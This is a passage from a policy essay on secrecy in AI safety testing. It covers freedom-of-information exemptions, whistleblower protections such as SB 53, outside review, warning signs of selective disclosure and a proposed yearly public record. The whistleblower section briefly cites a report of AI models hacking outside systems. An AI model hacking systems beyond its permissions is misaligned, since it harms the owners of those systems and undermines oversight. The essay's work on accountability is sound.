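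| Foreign relations | Exempt if properly classified | Exempt if release would harm relations or if a foreign government supplied it in confidence, after weighing the public interest |
| Trade secrets | Exempt, as is other confidential commercial information from a company | Exempt, as is information that would harm commercial interests, after weighing the public interest |

British law also exempts information if releasing it would be an unlawful breach of confidence. Appeals are cheaper in the UK because the Information Commissioner can read the disputed record and order its release, whereas in the United States the requester normally has to sue. But the American exemptions do not allow an agency to withhold anything from Congress.

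The American exemption for commercial information became broader in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the test courts had used, which asked whether release would cause a company substantial competitive harm. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An AI institute that promises a developer confidentiality for everything before testing begins may therefore be deciding what the public can later obtain. It should limit the promise to information whose release would do harm.

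Requests work badly against deep secrets because people can't easily ask for records they have never heard of, as Unredacted's *what is deep secrecy* (2010) observes. Officials in both countries may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. Refusing is reasonable if confirming the record would expose a source, but an institute that publicly tests AI models has little reason to do so for an ordinary test.

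In American lawsuits, judges can make an agency list the documents it is withholding and give its reason for each. An institute could publish a similar list every year without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can reveal a deep secret. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Staff whose warnings are dismissed need somewhere else to report them, and some protection if they do.

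AI companies have not always left their staff free to speak out. Until the press exposed the practice in May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened to take away shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. California's SB 53 now forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But its protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger may have to rely on weaker general laws.

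The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the policymakers who signed the Paris Declaration also promised secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A tester on loan to another country's institute would need to know which government's channel to use.

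A reporting channel can fail if reports must pass through the people they are about. In 2019 an American intelligence employee complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting head of national intelligence did not pass it to Congress. The inspector general then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without describing it, which turned a deep secret into a shallow one. Congress obtained the complaint within three weeks. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

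The safest way for employees to report concerns about AI would be through a confidential channel to a reviewer outside both the company and the institute. If an official blocked a report, the reviewer could tell a legislature that the report existed. Employees should not have to reveal working attack methods to have their concerns heard, and the law should not protect someone who posts those methods online when a confidential channel was available.

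### The case from outside

Many governments have no part in these checks. India has an AI safety institute but does not belong to the Network, and Kenya is the Network's only African member. A hospital in Lagos may use the same model as one in London, but Nigeria's parliament can't summon the British testers or obtain a confidential result under British freedom of information law.

These governments need warnings and conclusions more than working attack methods. They also have a claim to help choose the reviewers, because a reviewer who answers only to the British and American governments has no particular reason to ask whether Nigeria should have been warned.

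In 2025, the UN created a scientific panel on AI with 40 experts from around the world. The panel bases its assessments on existing research, so it can't check results it hasn't seen. The Network could let a few of the panel's experts read a sample of its confidential results and report whether the public summaries were fair.

Civil society groups make a similar argument about their own exclusion. The researchers who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter want evaluators to disclose the terms of their access, so that readers can judge how much to trust a result that finds no problems. CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Declaration lacks force also applies to secrecy, because nobody can appeal when a signatory calls a finding sensitive. Companies may answer that campaigners would use every finding against them. That could justify giving campaigners only the public version of a result, but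 it doesn't justify hiding the terms on which a company allowed the test.

### Signs that secrecy is hiding a failure

People who can't see a secret can still examine how officials keep it. One warning sign is a missing or vague reason for the secrecy. If officials say they are withholding prompts because the prompts still work, a reviewer can test that claim, but "for security reasons" could justify keeping almost anything secret. If publishing the reason would reveal the secret, officials can give the reason to the reviewer privately.

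A secret with no end date is also suspicious, though less so, because officials may not know when release will be safe. Anthropic and OpenAI set no date for disclosing the encryption weaknesses, but they had told the government about them and given a convincing reason for secrecy.

Selective release is stronger evidence, because it shows that officials are willing to discuss the subject when it suits them. In October 2002 the US government published a paper on Iraq's weapons that left out many of the doubts and disagreements in the secret assessment it was based on. Suppose an AI institute tests 20 models and finds serious problems in six. If it publishes 12 of the 14 clean results and only one of the six bad ones, readers will see problems in 8% of the published tests, although the true figure is 30%. If the institute also published the total number of tests, readers still could not work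 out the true figure, but they would know that seven results were missing.

The last sign is a reviewer chosen by the people under review. This is common in business, and many such reviewers are honest. It becomes a serious concern when the company or agency also sets the review's scope, can end the contract and decides what to publish. The White House accord does not rule out any of these.

### A minimum public record

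Every confidential arrangement on AI should have a short public record, which officials update once a year. This is how it might look for two institutes that exchange test results before models come out:

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Existence | Institutes A and B have had an agreement since 1 March 2027 |
| Purpose | To find and repair dangerous flaws before release |
| Parties | Both institutes, and the four developers that supply models |
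| Categories withheld | Test questions, working prompts, trade secrets and unreleased scores, with a reason and review date for each |
| Yearly counts | 20 tests, 13 results published, 7 withheld, 2 urgent warnings, 1 leak |
| Reviewer | A retired judge and two technical experts, appointed by both parliaments for five years, who read all seven withheld results and disagreed with the secrecy of one |

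Governments can publish this even where no publication law covers the agreement. The entry for the reviewer matters most, because readers learn from it whether anyone independent has seen the contents. The reviewer should write that entry.

Counts alone can mislead. American agencies reported 23,421,098 classification decisions in the 2008 fiscal year, according to Pozen, but that figure doesn't show how many were justified. A count becomes useful when readers can compare it with the number of results published or with the previous year's count. If an exact number would reveal something secret, officials can publish a range, as American technology companies do for secret government demands for data.

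Occasionally even the existence of an arrangement will need to stay secret, as it may have when the AI companies first reported the encryption weaknesses. In such cases, the officials in charge should tell the reviewers about the arrangement on the first day and publish the record within six months. Only the reviewers should be able to extend that deadline, for a fixed period each time, and the published record should include the number of extensions.
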